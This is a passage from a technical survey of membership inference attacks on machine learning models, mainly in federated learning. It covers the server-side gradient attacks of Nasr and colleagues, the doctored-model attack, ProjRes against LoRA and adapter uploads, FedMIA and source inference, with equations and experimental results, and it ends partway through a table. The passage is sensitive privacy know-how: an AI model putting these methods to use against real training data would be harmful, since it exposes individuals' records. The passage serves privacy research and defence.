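| Undefended | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
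| DP-SGD, least accurate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, more accurate | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, most accurate | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

The researchers tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and gave up any useful privacy guarantee. Epsilon was above 3,000 for the least accurate version and above 100 million for the second least accurate. Even so, the version with 91.1% accuracy exposed less than a fifth as many canaries as SELENA. Clipping probably helps by limiting the influence of each mislabelled image.

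Earlier comparisons made DP-SGD look much worse because they used far more noise or older training methods. Tang and colleagues' DP-SGD model, with an epsilon of 4, was 56.0% accurate on the purchase data, compared with 79.3% for SELENA. The best DP-SGD model in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison reached 52.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

DP-SGD loses its advantage at the highest accuracies. When Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8%, it was still less accurate than SELENA and exposed more canaries. They suspect that a network can't reach very high accuracy on this dataset without memorising some rare images. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts their broader conclusion and treats differential privacy as a reasonable defence when tuned for a practical balance between privacy and accuracy.

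### Average risk and individual risk

In their defence, these schemes still lower the average risk. SELENA halved the share of ordinary members found. Data-free distillation cut it by nine tenths, a better result than that of the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy, and also classified new images slightly better. Tang and colleagues also argue that conflicting near-duplicates are rare, and a weakness that affects few records barely changes the average.

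Aerni and colleagues found real examples in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "aeroplane". They didn't show that such pairs are common, but one is enough for their purpose because they want to know the risk to the worst-off person. A hospital that promises every patient confidentiality also needs to know that risk. A company that only wants to reduce the total number of exposed records could reasonably give more weight to the average risk.

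Highly exposed records aren't extremely rare, at least without a defence. In the undefended CIFAR-10 models, the attack found the most vulnerable 1% of images 63% of the time. It is less certain how closely the canaries match the worst natural records under each defence, because the researchers directly checked this only for undefended models. They also used only one dataset.

Their tests did not include DMP, RepKD or PATE. DMP may share some of SELENA's weakness. If the teacher has memorised the wrong label for a training image, it may confidently give that label to a reference image that closely resembles it. The prediction would then have low entropy, so DMP's entropy rule would not reliably remove the reference image. PATE's guarantee covers both mislabelled and ordinary records, because any one record can change only one teacher's vote, but the strength of the protection depends on the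 total epsilon.

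## What federated updates reveal to the server and to other clients

In federated learning, the likeliest attackers are the participants themselves, but the server and the clients see very different things.

### The server's view and a fellow client's view

The operator of an honest-but-curious server runs the protocol correctly but studies everything the clients send. In each round, the operator sees the weights sent to a client and the weights the client returns, so the difference between them reflects only that client's data.

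A fellow client receives only the averaged model. It can still subtract its own contribution, because it knows what it sent. If $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data and client 1 returned the weights $w^1_{t+1}$, the average of the others is

$$\frac{N\,w_{t+1} - w^1_{t+1}}{N-1}.$$

A client can subtract its own update from the aggregate to get the combined update of the others. With two clients, the result is exactly the other client's update, so a fellow client sees as much as the server does. With five, it is a blend of four updates, and even a successful attack shows only that one of the four clients holds the record. *CMI* (Zheng and Li, 2023) therefore excludes fellow clients as attackers when it studies attacks on one chosen client.

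Bai and colleagues distinguish federations of a few organisations, such as hospitals, from those of many phones or other devices. Other clients are a serious threat mainly in the first kind. The server sees individual updates in both kinds, unless the clients use secure aggregation to hide them.

### Why gradients can reveal more than outputs

Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker with a model's weights gains nothing by extending a black-box attack from the final prediction to the outputs of the hidden layers. On an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 74.6% using the final prediction, 74.1% using the layer before it, and 74.6% using the last three layers together. Early layers respond to simple features that new images share, and whatever the later layers retain about particular images also shows in the prediction.

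Gradients can reveal more about membership than losses do. Suppose a classifier gives a member and a non-member the same 99% confidence. Their losses are equal, so a loss threshold can't separate them, but their gradients can still differ because training pushes only members' gradients towards zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that the gradient, which has one entry for every weight and often millions in total, can't generalise fully from a much smaller number of training records. In their network for shoppers' purchases, the last layer's gradient shrank during training for members but not for non-members.

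Using gradients instead of outputs raised attack accuracy from 67.7% to 74.3% on a DenseNet, but only from 62.2% to 64.3% on a ResNet with a similar gap between training and test accuracy. The DenseNet had more capacity to memorise its training data, with 25.6 million weights to the ResNet's 1.7 million. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy of the output-based attack on the DenseNet as 54.5%, rather than the 67.7% in the detailed results, which triples the apparent gain.

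Researchers disagree about how much white-box access to a finished model helps membership inference. Carlini and colleagues added gradient sizes to LiRA and got a higher AUC, but found no more members at low false positive rates. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derived the optimal attack under certain assumptions about how trained weights are distributed. That attack depends only on the loss, so black-box access would be enough. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this conclusion fails for models trained with stochastic gradient descent, where the optimal attack does need the weights. A federated server also sees many versions of the model and each client's changes to it, an advantage that none of these three studies considers.

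### The attack of Nasr and colleagues

To test one record, the attacker proceeds layer by layer:

1. Run the target model on the record and keep the output of every layer, the final prediction and the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights.
3. Pass each of these, along with the record's true class, through its own small network.
4. Combine the results in a further network that returns a single membership score.

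Treating the layers separately lets the attack learn which ones matter. The last layers mattered most. On the AlexNet, gradients from the last layer alone gave 75.1%, and adding three more layers raised this by only 0.05 points. In federated learning, the attacker repeats the first two steps on every version of the model it has seen and combines the results into one input for a single attack model.

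In the supervised version, the attacker already knows some members and non-members and trains the score to tell them apart. The unsupervised version needs no known members. It trains the attack model to compress its inputs into one number from which a second network can reconstruct the most informative quantities, such as the loss, the confidence in the correct class and the size of the gradient. A clustering algorithm then splits the candidates into two groups by this number, and the attacker labels the group with larger gradients as non-members. Against five conventionally trained models, this attack was 1 to 7 points more accurate than one trained on a single shadow model. The candidates must include both members and non-members, because the algorithm would also split a list of only non-members into two groups.

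### Results with four clients

In the federated experiments, four clients each made one pass over their own data per round. The server's attack used five of these rounds. "Passive" here means that the attacker only observed.

| Dataset and network | Training records, stand-alone / per client | Stand-alone model | Passive server | Passive fellow client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 50,000 / 30,000 | 75.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% |
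| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 50,000 / 30,000 | 74.3% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Purchases, fully connected | 20,000 / 10,000 | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Texas hospital records, fully connected | 10,000 / 8,000 | 68.3% | 66.4% | 62.4% |

The server's attack was always more successful than the fellow client's, by 4 to 12 points. It did better than an attack on a conventionally trained model for the two image networks and slightly worse for the other two. Nasr and colleagues attribute the lower figures to averaging, which dilutes each client's influence on the next shared model.

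The image experiments also used averaging, so it can't explain the difference between the two pairs. Other things changed with the switch to federated training. Each client had less data than the stand-alone model, which encourages overfitting, but the four together had more data in the purchase and hospital experiments. Four clients with 30,000 images each must also have shared many of them, because CIFAR-100 contains only 60,000, and averaging dilutes a record's effect less when several clients train on it. The stand-alone image models came from public repositories whose owners had tuned them for test accuracy, while Nasr and colleagues trained the federated ones themselves, for up to 300 passes. We therefore can't tell from the table whether federated training raises or lowers the risk.

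The attacker also knew more about a hospital's patients than most servers would. The attack model's training data included known members equal in number to half of a client's records, such as 4,000 for a client with 8,000 hospital records.

The server's attack is much more accurate when the server observes later rounds of training. Against the AlexNet, accuracy was only 57.4% when all five observations came from the first 25 rounds. It rose to 76.5% when they were spread over the first 50 rounds, and to 79.5% over the first 250. It was highest, at 85.1%, when the server skipped the early rounds and observed every fiftieth round from 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model first learns features common to the whole dataset and only later fits unusual records. A client that left the federation early would then reveal much less to this attack than one that stayed to the end.

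A fellow client's attack on the AlexNet became much less accurate as the number of participants grew, falling from 89.0% with two to 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The main results give 73.1% for four, so gaps of a few points mean little. The signal would presumably be far weaker with thousands of phones, but an experiment with at most five clients is too small to establish that.

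### Attackers who interfere with training

The server or a client can also test whether a record is in the training data by altering the shared model. In Nasr and colleagues' gradient ascent attack, the attacker changes the model so that it does worse on the target record. If a client holds that record, its next round of training quickly repairs the damage, but otherwise most of the damage remains.

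Only the server can isolate a client, by withholding the other clients' updates and sending the client's own model back to it. The client then unknowingly trains alone, and its model retains more information about the client's records.

| Dataset and network | Passive server | Gradient ascent | Isolation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
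| Purchases | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| Texas hospital records | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |

The gradient ascent tests used only 100 members and 100 non-members, so chance could easily move a single figure by two or three points, but the gains are all in the same direction. A fellow client gained 3 to 5 points from gradient ascent.

Zheng and Li object that earlier studies let the server pick its target in every round. If a server chooses a tenth of the clients at random in each of 100 rounds, the probability that a given client takes part in all of them is $10^{-100}$, and a client that noticed would know something was wrong. They propose limiting how often the server picks the target to two standard deviations above the average, which here is 16 rounds. With 100 clients, there is about an 87% chance that at least one reaches that number by luck, so a target picked that often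 would not look suspicious. In their attack, the server pushes the model towards a wrong label for each target record and checks whether the client's training corrects it. Even within the 16-round limit, the attack was over 90% accurate against clients with no defence.

*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to attacks by malicious clients. In its attack, FedPoisonMIA, a malicious client sends updates that favour wrong labels for the target records, mixed with ordinary training so that a server screening for unusual updates doesn't reject them. On the hospital data with plain averaging, the attack was 89.7% accurate, compared with 82.6% for gradient ascent and 64.3% for a passive client. These figures overstate how well all three attacks would work in practice, because each comes from the attack's best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify. The main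 version of FedPoisonMIA also assumes that the attacker can see the honest clients' updates, though without them accuracy on the hospital data was still 84.3%. Accuracy fell as the number of honest clients increased. A defence that discards updates pointing in unusual directions lowered it from 89.7% to 80.3%.

A server that sends out a doctored model can infer membership even more accurately. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues designed such a model in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022). One chosen value in the model changes during training only if the client holds the target record. The server needs a single round and no other data. In tests with 32 to 8,192 records per client, the attack made no mistakes. The few errors in their earlier trials came from duplicate images, which led them to find 14 exact copies in the CIFAR-100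 training set.

Pichler and colleagues call this attack a proof of concept. The doctored model is useless for its official task, and Zheng and Li consider the structure it requires very easy to detect, but most clients never check for it. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela tested a check for abnormal weights against a related attack that infers private attributes. With the check in place, that attack did no better than guessing.

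Attacks that use doctored models also work against clients whose own models barely overfit. They detect a record's effect on the gradient, which is present the first time a client trains on that record. Regularisation and early stopping therefore offer little protection.

### Language models with mostly frozen weights

Sending every weight of a large language model back and forth in each round would be impractical for most clients. Federations therefore freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones. Adapters are small extra layers inserted between the existing ones. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

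$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, the client trains and uploads only 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

Smaller uploads often leak less to older attacks. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, point out that shadow models the size of a large language model also take a lot of compute to train, and that fine-tuning finishes quickly, which leaves little change over time to exploit. In their example, BERT had almost converged after one pass over a set of film reviews, while an image network needed more than twenty passes on CIFAR-10. They ran seven older attacks on four federated language models, and none reached an AUC above 0.75.

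Freezing most of the weights doesn't prevent membership inference, even outside federated learning. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.775 for an attack that compares models fine-tuned with LoRA to the pretrained model. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a dishonest server can infer membership perfectly if clients train fully connected layers and send unprotected gradients. It also proves a high success rate for self-attention layers.

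### The projection-residual attack

Deng and colleagues' attack, ProjRes, needs no doctored model. An honest-but-curious server can run it on one upload from one client.

It relies on a property of any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Let $x_i$ be the vector that enters the layer for token $i$, and let $\delta_i$ describe how the loss would change if the layer's output for that token changed. The gradient over a batch is

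$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}.$$

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so all the rows lie in the span of the client's inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, that span is a lower-dimensional subspace. The input vectors of members lie inside it, and those of other texts almost never do.

For example, the training inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ span a plane that the server can recover from the gradient without knowing either input. The vector $(1,0,1)$ lies in this plane, so its distance from the plane is zero. For $(1,1,0)$, which lies outside the plane, the nearest point in the plane is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, and the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates add up to 2.

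The server does the same thing on a larger scale:

1. Run the candidate text through the model up to the trainable layer and keep the resulting vector $f(x)$.
2. Find the space spanned by the rows of the gradient that the client uploaded for that layer.
3. Project $f(x)$ onto this space, which gives the nearest point $f(x)^{\text{rec}}$.
4. Add up the absolute differences, $r = \|f(x) - f(x)^{\text{rec}}\|_1$, and call the text a member if $r$ is below a small threshold such as 0.01.

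Deng and colleagues simulated 30 clients that trained adapters on batches of 16 texts. The table gives the attack's AUC.

| Texts | BERT-Base | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged for grammar (CoLA) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tips about businesses (Yelp) | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
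| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.731 | 0.867 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the attack on BERT identified 84% of the Yelp members and misclassified none of 100 non-members. That sample is too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the result is far stronger than a high average accuracy alone would suggest.

Long texts weaken the attack because they contain more tokens. By the paper's theorem, the exact relationship holds only when the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs and no more tokens than it has outputs. BERT's vectors have 768 entries and the adapter halved them, so the limit was 384 tokens. Sixteen short sentences usually fit within that limit, but sixteen full film reviews do not. Beyond it, members still tend to lie closer to the space than non-members. On Qwen2.5, with batches of 1,024 sentences, the attack reached an AUC of 0.958 against LoRA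 but only 0.637 against an adapter. The results for intermediate batch sizes are less reliable, because those for 384 and 640 are identical for all five types of trainable layer, as are those for 512 and 786. This looks like a copying error.

Unlike the attack of Nasr and colleagues, ProjRes does not depend on memorisation or a small federation. On the grammar data, its AUC was 1.000 after both the first pass and the four-hundredth, and increasing the number of clients from 5 to 200 made no difference. But it detects only the records in the batch used to compute a single upload. Deng and colleagues had each client send the gradient of one batch. A client that trained on many batches before uploading, as in federated averaging, would combine the inputs of all of them and exceed the token limit much sooner.

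The paper's summary describes the attack as effective even under strong differential privacy, but its detailed results don't support this. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to BERT's gradients stopped the attack, leaving it with an AUC of 0.524 for batches of 16. That much noise also made the model useless, cutting its accuracy on the grammar task from about 91% to 51%. With a tenth of that noise, the model kept 84% accuracy, but the attack had an AUC of 0.863.

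*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack designed to recover the training text itself from adapter updates, rather than only infer membership.

*FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) proposes a defence aimed at the geometry that ProjRes exploits. Before training, the server computes the first of the two thin matrices from public text and freezes it, so clients train and upload only the second. A fixed projection $Q$ then reduces private inputs to a few dimensions before they reach the trainable weights, and the gradient becomes $\sum_i \delta_i (Q x_i)^{\top}$. If a batch contains enough varied tokens, its projected inputs span this smaller space, so members and non-members both lie in the span and the residual no longer separates them.

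In most of the 12 settings with BERT and GPT-2 Large, the defence brought the attack's AUC close to 0.5, with task accuracy near that of the undefended model. The protection depends on the batch filling the smaller space. A client with a few short texts might leave part of it empty, and a server that knew about the defence could look for the gap there.

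## Attacks that follow a record through many rounds

In a trajectory attack, a server that keeps every update scores a record in each round and combines the scores. Nasr and colleagues' attack combined five rounds and needed a very large input for each. Trajectory attacks reduce each round to a single number, so they can use hundreds of rounds.

### Why more rounds help

Suppose that in one round the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the members' mean is half a standard deviation higher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds 0.5% of members. Averaging the scores from $n$ independent rounds leaves the gap between the means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. After sixteen rounds, the means are two standard deviations apart, and the attacker finds 13.8% of members at the same false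 positive rate.

Real rounds aren't independent. Each one starts from the model that the previous round produced, and a photograph that is easy to classify in one round is usually easy in the next. Averaging can't remove noise that repeats. If a record's scores in any two rounds have a correlation of $\rho$, the separation in standard deviations is

$$d_n = 0.5\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

| Rounds | Members found, independent rounds | Members found, correlation of 0.2 |
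|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 82% | 2.2% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the attacker could not exceed 2.4% however many rounds they used. Choosing rounds that are far apart helps, as does subtracting whatever stays the same from round to round, such as how hard the record is.

### Confidence from round to round

Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, recorded only the client model's confidence in the correct class after each observed round. They trained a small network to tell members' sequences of confidence values from non-members'. In the same four-client setting and five rounds as Nasr and colleagues, their attack on an AlexNet was 89.5% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the older attack. Their attack model took up about 1 MB instead of 1 GB. On the purchase data, their attack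 was less accurate than the older one, at 60.1% compared with 72.4%.

Their results also suggest that the rounds provide overlapping information. Using 30 rounds instead of five on the purchase data raised accuracy only to 62.3%. If the rounds had been independent and equally informative, accuracy would have been about 73%, assuming normal distributions. On the AlexNet, using the last ten rounds gave 87.9%, slightly less than using five rounds spread between rounds 100 and 300.

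This attack needs 2,000 known members of the client's data. CS-MIA, a similar attack that Gu, Bai and Xu published in 2022, instead uses a shadow model that the attacker trains alongside the real federation. Its published results were excellent, but Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez found an error in the code (*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, 2025). The program reshuffled the records every round, so each sequence mixed confidences from several records, though members were still mixed only with members.

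If the same thing happened to the test data, it could explain the high published accuracy. Scores from different members are much closer to independent than one member's scores in successive rounds, so the bug would have produced something like the middle column of the table. The corrected attack was less accurate than the original paper reported, but it still worked. With three clients training on CIFAR-100, it was 87% accurate when run by an honest-but-curious server and 74% when run by a fellow client. On the purchase data, the figures were 70% and 67%.

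Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez also propose an attack that records the length of the last layer's gradient in each round. It works on models that predict a quantity, such as a price, which have no class confidences to record.

### Comparing an update with the record's gradient

A server can also check whether a client's update points in the direction that training on the record would push it. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) base two attacks on this idea in *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models*. They observed that when a very large network generalises well, the gradients of different records behave like independent random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

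Let $g$ be the record's gradient at the global model and $u$ the client's update, written as a gradient. In a simplified form of the version that Bai and colleagues give, the gradient-difference attack calls the record a member if

$$\|u\|^2 - \|u-g\|^2 > 0.$$

The left side equals $2\langle u,g\rangle - \|g\|^2$. If $u$ is a sum of perpendicular gradients that includes $g$, then $\langle u,g\rangle = \|g\|^2$ and the result is positive. If $g$ isn't in the sum, $\langle u,g\rangle$ is close to zero and the result is negative. The full version adds up the record's gradients for every possible label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

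This test depends on scale. If the client averages its gradients over 100 records instead of adding them, $\langle u,g\rangle$ shrinks to a hundredth of $\|g\|^2$ and the result is negative even for members. The other attack avoids the problem by using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

The cosine attack would be almost perfect if the gradients of a client's records were perpendicular and equally long. For a client with 5,000 such records, a member's cosine is $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.014. A non-member's cosine in a network with a million weights is typically around $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.001. Consistent with this calculation, Li, Li and Ribeiro found that the attack improved as networks got larger.

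In practice, gradients from records of the same class push the weights in similar directions, and a client usually takes many steps before uploading. In later tests with 5,000 images per client, an attack using the cosine from a single round identified only 7.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### How FedMIA works

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the other clients' updates in place of LiRA's shadow models. In each round, the other clients start from the same global model as the target client and train on their own data. If the target client holds the record being tested and no two clients share a record, all the other updates are examples of training without it.

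The server has no matching examples of training with the record, so FedMIA uses a one-tailed test. It asks only how unusual the target client's update would be if the client didn't hold the record, much as the offline variant of LiRA does. The attack takes four steps:

1. In each round $t$, reduce every client's update to one number. FedMIA-I uses the loss of the client's model on the record. FedMIA-II uses the cosine similarity between the update $I_k^t$ and the record's gradient $g^t$ at the global model:

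$$M_k^t = \frac{\langle I_k^t,\, g^t\rangle}{\|I_k^t\|\,\|g^t\|}.$$

2. Take the numbers for the other clients and discard any that lie more than three standard deviations above their mean, because those clients may hold the record. Fit a normal curve with mean $\mu^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma^t$ to the rest.
3. Compute the share of this curve that lies below the target client's number. For the loss, where members have low values, use the share above it.
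4. Average these shares over all $T$ rounds, and call the record a member of the client's data if the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_{\text{target}}^t-\mu^t}{\sigma^t}\right) > \delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the other clients' cosines have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and the target client's is 0.018. That is two standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.98. If the target's cosine is half a standard deviation above the mean in the next round, that round gives 0.69, and the average of the two is 0.83. A non-member should average about 0.5.

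Comparing clients within a round removes some of the error that repeats from round to round. An easy photograph has a low loss under every client's model, so being easy no longer makes it look like part of the target client's training data. But if the target client holds many photographs that resemble the record, its update may stand out in every round even though it never trained on the record.

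The server can't work out the threshold from the formula alone. With 300 independent rounds and perfectly fitted curves, a threshold of about 0.55 would misclassify one non-member in a thousand as a member. If the underlying scores had a correlation of 0.2 between rounds, the threshold would have to be about 0.85 to keep the same rate. The server therefore needs some records it knows are non-members, but it doesn't need known members or shadow models.

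The attack also weakens if clients share records, as two hospitals that treated the same patient might. Suppose the target client's number would normally be three standard deviations above the mean for nine other clients. If one of the nine also holds the record and has an equally high number, it raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so the target client's number is only about two standard deviations above the mean.

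Step 2 is meant to prevent this, but it can't in a small federation. Among nine numbers, none can lie more than $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, standard deviations above their mean. The filter therefore can't discard anything when there are ten clients, as in most of the experiments, and needs at least twelve before it can.

### What FedMIA found

The table shows the share of members that each attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% when ten clients trained on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds. It separates the benefit of using many rounds from the benefit of comparing clients.

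| Measure | Rounds combined | Compared with other clients | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No | No | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Loss | Yes | No | 25.3% | 16.8% |
| Loss (FedMIA-I) | Yes | Yes | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| Cosine | No | No | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Cosine | Yes | No | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Cosine (FedMIA-II) | Yes | Yes | 67.0% | 68.7% |

Combining rounds produced most of the gain for the cosine. For the loss, comparing clients mattered at least as much as combining rounds, probably because the loss depends heavily on how hard a record is. The comparison helped less with a ResNet18 trained on photographs of skin diseases. There, combining losses over many rounds found 32.2% of members without comparing clients, while the two versions of FedMIA found 35.6% and 31.8%. FedMIA found at most 4.5% of members when the targets were image generators trained by clients that share embeddings instead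 of whole models.

These figures may overstate how well the attack separates members from records that no client holds. Most of the non-members in the tests were training images from other clients. When another client holds a record, that client's number raises the comparison curve, which makes the attack less likely to conclude wrongly that the target client holds the record.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the federation:

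- **Number of clients.** FedMIA-II found more members as the number of clients grew. A larger comparison group can't be the only reason, because the loss attack that ignores other clients improved too. The result contrasts with a fellow client's attack, which gets weaker as more updates go into the average.
- **Local epochs.** Both FedMIA-II and the loss attack became much stronger as each client made more passes over its data per round, from one up to nine. More passes give the client's model longer to fit its own records before the server averages it with the others.
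- **Rounds.** Success rose quickly until about round 200 and then slipped slightly. The learning rate fell by 1% per round, to about a twentieth of its starting value by the end, so the last rounds may have added little new information.
- **Uneven data.** With classes spread evenly over clients, FedMIA-II found 67.0% of members on the AlexNet. This rose to 83.1% with moderately uneven classes and 98.4% with very uneven ones.

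The last result is the least informative about memorisation, because members and non-members no longer come from the same distribution. If one client holds nearly all the photographs of tractors, any such photograph probably belongs to that client. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this for the extreme case of a client with only one class. An evaluator could compare the attack with a guess based on the label alone to see how much the updates add.

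### Source inference

A server may already know that a record was in the joint training data and want to know which client supplied it. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) introduced this question, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied it further in *Source Inference Attacks*. The answer can do additional harm, because knowing which hospital contributed a patient's record may reveal roughly where the patient lives.

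Their rule is to compute the record's loss under every client's model and name the client with the lowest. To justify it, they assume that training produces random weights and favours those with low loss on the client's data, to a degree set by a temperature $\gamma$. Let $\lambda$ be the prior probability that client $k$ holds the record, $\ell_k$ the loss under its model, and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ a typical loss under models trained without the record. If the server knew who held all the other records, the probability $P_k$ that client $k$ holds this one would satisfy

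$$\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k} = \frac{\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_k}{\gamma} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

With ten clients, the prior is 10%. If client $k$'s loss is no lower than usual, the probability stays at 10%. If it is lower by $2.2\gamma$, the probability rises to 50%. But the rule always selects a client, even when none holds the record. With FedMIA, an attacker can instead conclude that a client doesn't have it.

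The table shows how often the rule picked the correct client out of ten, in the best of 20 rounds. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Dataset | Passes per round | Even classes | Moderately uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 16.6% | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 51.1% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 12.1% | 23.7% | 58.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 13.5% | 22.1% | 42.3% |

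Hu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overfitting, which uneven data makes worse. But a client that holds most of the sevens will tend to have the lowest loss on any seven, including those it never saw, so the right-hand columns partly reflect the labels again. The even-classes column is better evidence that individual records have a detectable effect on the model. In that column, extra passes made a large difference on CIFAR-10 and almost none on the digits, which the models barely overfitted.

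### One person with many records

A person may have dozens of records, such as hospital visits or purchases from different shops, spread over several clients. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this person a subject. Their attacker tries to infer whether any client trained on any of the subject's data. The attacker has some examples of that data, such as photographs of the same face, but not necessarily the ones used in training.

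In subject-level inference, a model can expose a person without memorising any single record. If the model treats a new photograph of someone in the training set like a training photograph, it reveals that the person's data was used in training. Ordinary membership inference would class the new photograph as a non-member and treat the same behaviour as good generalisation.

The loss-across-rounds attack adds up the losses on the attacker's examples after each round $i$ to get a total $c_i$. It then counts the rounds in which the total fell:

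$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbb{1}[c_i < c_{i-1}].$$

The attacker calls the subject a member if the count passes a threshold, which they set using a few people whose membership they know. A simpler attack uses only the final model and counts how many of the examples have a loss below a fixed value.

Suri and colleagues tested both attacks on handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Half the people were members, and their images were spread over 16 clients. The simpler attack identified membership with 82% accuracy using different images by the same writers. Both attacks worked after only two rounds of training, before the model had overfitted. Knowing the membership of about five people was enough to set a useful threshold.

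Following the loss across rounds worked better than using one model in almost every comparison, but the gain was negligible. Counting the drops in loss ignores their size, and the final loss already reflects much of what happened in earlier rounds. Each subject also supplies up to 100 examples, which gives the attacker another source of repetition.

FedMIA's comparison between clients would work poorly for this problem. Even if no two clients share an image, all 16 may hold images by the same writer, so no client's update would stand out. The loss attacks don't need to single out a client and can use the global model.

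The attacks failed on lines from Shakespeare's plays, where each subject was a character and the model predicted the next letter. Accuracy was 50% to 51%, and the losses on members and non-members were almost identical. Suri and colleagues think this is because the characters all use letters in much the same way, so training on one character's lines teaches the model little that is specific to that character.

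## Sharing predictions or sparse updates instead of full weights

Clients in a federation can send less than their full weights. In federated distillation, they send their models' predictions on a public dataset. In federated pruning and update sparsification, they send only some of the weights or only the largest changes. Both approaches save bandwidth and give the server less data to use in an attack, but they don't always reveal much less about membership.

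### One round of FedMD

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, designed a scheme for clients that each want their own network architecture, such as hospitals with different needs. A server can't average weights from networks with different structures, but it can average their predictions. Before the first round, each client trains its model on a labelled public dataset and then on its private records. Each round has four steps:

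1. The server picks some public records, 5,000 in the experiments. Each client $k$ runs its model $f_k$ on them and sends back its raw outputs for every class.
2. The server averages the outputs of all $m$ clients for each record:

$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x).$$

3. Each client trains its model to match these averages on the public records.
4. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private records.

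With ten classes, a client sends 50,000 numbers per round. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so sending its weights would take over 200 times as many numbers.

Each client acts as a teacher when it sends predictions to the server and as a student when it trains on the averaged predictions. A client computes its predictions from its weights, so by the post-processing rule they can't reveal more than the weights of the same model. They can still reveal a lot, since Jagielski and colleagues found traces of a teacher's training records in its predictions on other records. Here the server also receives new predictions every round, after the client has trained on its private data again.

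### Early evidence that predictions leak less

Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) argued early on that sharing predictions reduces the risk of membership inference. Their scheme, Cronus, resembles FedMD but doesn't need labels for the public data. They built it mainly to resist malicious clients, so the server discards outlying predictions before averaging.

The comparison of Cronus with federated averaging used four clients and a server that already knew half of the target client's records. In the active attack, the server used gradient ascent to tamper with what it sent back. The test accuracies come from federations of 16 or 32 clients.

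| Dataset | Passive attack accuracy, weights → predictions | Active attack accuracy, weights → predictions | Test accuracy, weights → predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
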